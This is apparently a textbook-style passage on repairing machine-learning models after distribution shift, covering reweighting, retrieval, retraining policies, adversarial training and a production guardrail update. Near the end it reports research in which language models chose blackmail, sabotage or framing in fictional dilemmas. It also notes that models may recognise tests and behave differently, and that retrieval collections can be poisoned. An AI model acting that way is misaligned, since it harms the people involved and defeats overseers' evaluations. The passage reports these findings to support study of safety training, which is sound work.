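Developers estimate the weights with a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input probability p of being new, that input's weight is p / (1 − p). The method fails when the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, as happened when Leong tried to adapt guardrails to new prompts. Reweighting cannot make up for inputs missing from the old data. If the correct answers have changed, reweighting only fits the model more closely to the outdated ones.

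Under label shift, the weights depend on the answer instead and equal P_new(y) / P_old(y). Repeating examples in rare languages is a rougher form of this weighting, and it reduced errors in those languages in the Google DeepMind experiments.

### Adding local examples

When the old data lack the new inputs or contain outdated answers, the model needs new information. A small amount can be enough if it comes from the right people. For example, records from the 250 Puerto Rican graduates improved an income model more than 250 randomly chosen records did.

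In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 examples from one Arab country would help a language model answer questions about others. They used about 3,200 three-option questions on food, weddings, family life and other everyday subjects in 13 countries. They either put the examples in the prompt or trained the model to prefer the answers in them to its own. The table shows the change in multiple-choice accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the 13 countries that supplied examples.

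| Model | Accuracy before | Examples in the prompt | Training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 34.6% | +3.6 | +22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.7% | +17.7 | +17.6 |
| ALLaM 7B (Arabic-centred) | 69.9% | −14.9 | +0.1 |
| SILMA 9B (Arabic-centred) | 70.8% | +0.5 | +1.1 |

Almheiri and colleagues conclude that cultural knowledge carries over between countries, but the 12 examples may mainly have taught the models how to answer this kind of question. Gemma-2 started at about the 33% expected from guessing, and 12 examples can't contain much about 13 countries. Examples from Indonesia and the United States also worked as well as Arab ones or better on multiple choice. When the researchers instead measured the probability each model assigned to the correct ending of a statement, neither method raised any model's average by more than 3.5 points.

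Local examples can also do harm. In the same experiment, ALLaM's accuracy fell by 25 points when its prompt included 12 Egyptian examples. Anyone who adds local data should therefore compare the model with a version given the same number of examples from an unrelated place. If both improve equally, the local content didn't cause the improvement.

### Broader pretraining and current documents

Pretraining a model on more varied data makes later inputs more likely to resemble something in its training data. Taori and colleagues found it to be the only approach that helped image classifiers across several natural shifts, though it didn't always help. Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model, so for most of them this repair means switching to a model that someone else has pretrained. Pretraining doesn't help when the right answer has changed since the training data ended.

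A language model can handle some of those changes by retrieving current documents. The system searches a collection for text relevant to the request and adds it to the prompt. If a platform bans a new kind of post, a guardrail that receives the current rulebook with each post could apply the ban the same day, without retraining. Retrieval works for written facts and rules. It helps less with gradual changes in what people find offensive, or with a skill such as recognising an unfamiliar object.

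Retrieval also gives an adversary a quicker way to change a model's answers than poisoning its training data. Adding a page to the collection the model searches may be enough, as may have happened with the chatbots that cited Pravda sites. Developers can reduce the risk by accepting documents only from approved sources and recording which documents influenced each answer, although approved sources will cover fewer subjects than the open web.

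### Methods that use only the old data

New data take time and money to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to make models robust using existing data. Many methods train a model on several domains, such as photos, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, and favour patterns that hold in all of them. Researchers hope these patterns will also hold in domains that were not in the training data.

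Many papers reported gains from such methods, but they used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2021) built DomainBed, a test bed with seven image datasets, to compare the methods under equal conditions. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each domain. Carefully tuned ordinary training had a higher average accuracy than the best published results. No specialised method they tested beat it by more than one point.

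Some of the earlier gains therefore came from comparisons with poorly tuned ordinary models. Choosing settings is a deeper problem. A method may have a setting for how strongly to penalise patterns that vary between domains, and the best value depends on the new domain. Choosing the value by accuracy on the new domain uses data that the method is supposed to do without, but a value chosen by accuracy on the training domains may not suit the new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

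A few training domains also provide too little information to rule out irrelevant patterns. Suppose each of 80 irrelevant patterns has an even chance of holding in any one domain. With three training domains, about ten of these patterns will hold in all three by luck, and nothing in the data will distinguish them from the patterns that matter. With ten training domains, probably none would hold in all ten.

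Later comparisons outside DomainBed found similar results. None of the twelve alternatives in *Wild-Time* consistently beat ordinary training on later data, and Wang, Liu and colleagues found that methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones on tabular data. A specialised method can still help when its assumptions match the cause of the drop in performance, but a developer needs some data from the new setting to know whether they do.

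### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Retraining on recent labelled data is the most direct repair for decay, but owners must decide when to do it. A fixed schedule wastes money when nothing has changed and can leave a failing model in use until the next scheduled retraining. Owners can instead retrain only when a monitor raises an alarm.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared the two on 1,347,681 loans issued between 2007 and 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. Their model, a boosted set of decision trees, predicts default from ten facts about the loan and the borrower, such as income, debt and credit score. They trained it on loans from before 2010 and then simulated nine years of use under four policies:

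- **Never update** the model.
- **Recalibrate yearly.** Adjust the predicted probabilities to match the previous year's defaults, without changing which borrowers the model considers riskier.
- **Retrain yearly** on the previous three years of loans.
- **Update after an alarm.** Compare each year's inputs with those of recent years. If they differ little, do nothing. If they differ moderately, recalibrate, but only if the predicted probabilities have become inaccurate. If they differ a lot, retrain, and recalibrate too if the model's performance has deteriorated.

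The researchers assumed that retraining costs five units and recalibrating costs one. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates, in percentage points. Instability is the sum of the average yearly changes in AUC and calibration error, both measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Average AUC | Calibration error | Instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
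| Never update | 60.8% | 3.5 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate yearly | 60.8% | 2.6 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain yearly | 66.1% | 2.5 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update after an alarm | 64.1% | 3.2 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly retraining gave the best predictions. The alarm policy achieved 62% of yearly retraining's gain in AUC at 27% of its cost, which is worthwhile if retraining is expensive. A bank would still retrain every year if two points of AUC prevented large losses.

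Rahman and Tabassum put more weight on stability, where the alarm policy came first. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because the 95% intervals for the alarm policy (0.026 to 0.069) and yearly retraining (0.028 to 0.066) overlap almost completely. The intervals are also doubtful, because they computed them by resampling the years, which scrambles the order that a measure of yearly change depends on. For the model that was never updated, the measured value of 0.032 is below the interval, which starts at 0.033. Stability can also be a misleading goal, since a model that is equally bad every year would get a perfect score.

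The alarm policy's results are probably optimistic too. The researchers tried 23 distinct versions of it on the same nine years and picked one with low instability at a moderate cost, which no lender could have done in 2010. The reported cost of 12 units also needs explaining, because the policy's one retraining and two recalibrations add up to only 7. The other five may be for initial training, which is not counted in the cost of the model that was never updated.

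A more serious flaw is that the alarm does not go off when the inputs look familiar, however far accuracy has fallen, so the policy would not respond to a pure concept shift. The simulation also assumes that the lender knows how each year's loans turned out by the start of the next, although borrowers can default years later.

An owner can avoid the main weaknesses of both approaches by retraining on a schedule, and earlier if accuracy drops on a labelled sample. The forgetting curve helps set the schedule. In the earlier three-period example of decay, accuracy fell by 6.5 points in the first period after the cutoff. If the owner can tolerate a loss of 5 points and the fall is steady, the model needs retraining after about three-quarters of a period.

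### Adversarial training and human review

New data from ordinary use may contain few of the inputs an adversary would try. Adversarial training supplies them by applying the min-max objective at every step, so the model learns from the most damaging changes the developer can find. Repeating this search can make training take several times as much computation.

Adversarial training accounts for much of the progress on RobustBench, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. It also protects only against the kinds of change the developer searched for, so an adversary who can make other changes may still succeed.

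Protection against manipulation can disappear when a developer updates a model for other reasons. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining Android malware detectors on new samples restored their accuracy over time but left them open to attack. Adversarial training protected them from attack but did not restore their accuracy over time. Only a combination of the two methods designed for both problems solved both. A developer who retrains a hardened model should therefore repeat the attack tests even if the threat has not changed.

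Handing uncertain cases to people requires no retraining. Suppose the spam filter from the first section is only 70% confident about messages containing "invoice", so it sends them all to a reviewer and classifies the rest itself. The table shows what happens to 1,000 messages in each setting described in that section.

| Setting | Messages for people to check | Filter's accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
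| Training | 200 | 95% |
| Accounts department | 600 | 95% |
| The word stops indicating spam | 200 | 95% |
| Spammers drop the word | 60 | 81% |

Having people review the messages the filter is unsure about works well after the concept shift, because those include every message whose correct answer changed. It also keeps the filter's accuracy up in the accounts department, but people have three times as much to check. It fails against the spammers, who avoid the word that triggers a review. The reviewers see only legitimate mail, and the filter passes all the spam with 95% confidence. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the cases the model was sure about.

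### A guardrail updated in production

Guardrails face new threats more often than most models do. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automatic way to update a guardrail that the Chinese company Sangfor sells to businesses. The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, so the results come partly from the vendor.

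The process starts when staff confirm that the guardrail is misjudging some new kind of request and collect at least 30 examples. Then:

1. Larger language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. For a new subject, the harmless ones concern the same subject, so the guardrail can't succeed just by blocking the topic.
2. Automatic checks remove mislabelled examples.
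3. The current guardrail judges each example several times. The system keeps every example that it gets wrong or is unsure about, and a portion of the easy ones.
4. The system trains a new guardrail from the original base model, using the examples from this round and all earlier ones.
5. The new version goes into service if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 out of 100 and it has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. Otherwise the system trains it further or generates new examples.

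In tests on two of the threats, leaving out the easy examples in step 3 lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points. Keeping all 4,000 examples did about as well as keeping the selected 2,200 to 2,700, so the selection mainly saved training time.

The paper follows six updates made between April and June 2026. Three dealt with new ways of disguising harmful requests and three with subjects the guardrail had not been trained on. This table gives the F1 scores out of 100.

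| New threat | Original version | Just before its update | Just after its update | Sixth update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disguise | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Second disguise | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Third disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

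Every update fixed the problem it targeted, and later updates hardly weakened the fix. Updates helped much less with threats still to come, raising the score on each of the last five by only 3 to 11 points before that threat's own update. The repairs also worked on versions of the three disguises that the researchers reproduced from published research, where scores rose from 71–82 to a final 92–97.

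The guardrail kept its older abilities. Its scores on six general safety tests changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points from the original version to the sixth update. It also wrongly blocked fewer harmless requests, at least on the two threats for which Ming and colleagues give separate rates. The share blocked fell from 17.8% to 1.5% on the gambling test and from 66.9% to 1.7% on the second disguise. The original version had caught 97.4% of the harmful requests in that disguise, but only by blocking most of the harmless ones too. These figures come from test sets built around each threat, so they don't show how often the guardrail blocks ordinary customers.

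An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. Over the two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, which involved a language with little training data, and staff took over. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so communities that are already badly served may wait longest for repairs.

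The rule for releasing a new version compares it only with the one before, so a threat fixed in the first update could lose 5 points in each of the next five, or 25 in all, without breaking the rule. This didn't happen here, but comparing each version with the best earlier score would prevent it. The tests also used fixed sets of requests, so they are weak evidence of how the latest version would perform against an adversary who studies it and adapts. Learning from live traffic also creates a risk of poisoning, which is one reason Sangfor still requires a person to confirm each threat.

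### Safety training that has to carry over

Developers of general-purpose language models can't write an update for every situation, so they choose examples of good conduct and rely on the model to behave well in situations the examples don't cover.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of safety training at Anthropic. Its main test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions in 22% of cases. The researchers trained copies of it on different material and measured the amount in tokens.

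| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so they resemble the test much less than the other material does. On that test, they worked as well as 28 times as much training on similar dilemmas. On a separate, broader set of automated audits, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct. A developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the two repairs equally good.

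The quality of the answers mattered at least as much as the kind of situation, so distance from the test isn't the whole explanation. Claude had rewritten the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, misconduct on the test was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Rewriting the answers to the similar dilemmas in the same way would show how much the answers and the situations each contributed.

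Training material without example answers also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Two models trained on identical safety examples could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of their intended behaviour.

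These results are encouraging, but Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with older and smaller Claude models, and Anthropic designed both the training and the audits. More recently, Lindsey (2026) wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because a method can generalise to one set of audits and still fail in situations that nobody thought to include.

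### An acceptance test

Before building a repair, the model's owner should set aside test data that nobody will use for training and write down the result the repair must achieve to pass each test. A good acceptance test has four parts.

The repaired model should do well on labelled examples from after its new training cutoff. If the developers train it on all the data through June, they can test it on data from July.

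**The worst group.** The evaluator should measure accuracy for each country, language and other important group, and check that the lowest figure hasn't fallen after the repair. The lowest of many measured accuracies is usually low partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 90% in each of 20 groups, and each group had 100 test examples, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 84%. It is therefore worth retesting the apparent worst group on new examples before concluding that the model fails there.

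A repair should face an adaptive attack, in which people who didn't build it try to defeat it, knowing how it works and with the same budget they had against the old model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an automated version for language models, in which AI agents change the task or its surroundings, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. Researchers turn the failures the agents find into fixed tests for later models.

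The **old test set** shows whether the repair damaged something that used to work. The old and repaired models should answer the same examples, so that the evaluator can count the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Suppose that, out of 1,000 examples, the repaired model gets 40 wrong that the old one got right, and 25 right that the old one got wrong. The net loss in accuracy is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 3.1. If the largest acceptable loss is 3 points, the evaluator needs a few more examples to be sure that the repaired model stays within it.

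After a concept shift, some old labels are wrong, so a successful repair will lower the score on the old data. Once the word "invoice" stopped indicating spam, the best simple rule was to flag nothing, but that rule scores 8 points lower on the old mail than the outdated filter does. The evaluator should relabel the old examples or keep only those whose labels are still correct.

Fixed tests can also mislead because a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a test score can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, which makes such tests more reliable for comparing an old model with its replacement than for predicting how often either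 will misbehave.

Here is how the results might look for a retrained spam filter, with invented figures:

| Test | Old filter | Repaired filter | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail from the newest month | 80% | 93% | At least 90% | Pass |
| Worst group (Polish mail) | 71% | 66% | No lower than before | Fail |
| Spam caught under adaptive attack | 5% | 55% | At least 50% | Pass |
| Old mail whose labels still hold | 95% | 93% | Loss of at most 3 points | Pass |

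The repaired filter is better for most users but worse for those who write in Polish. Its owner could use it for English mail now and keep the old filter for Polish mail until the developers collect and label more Polish examples.
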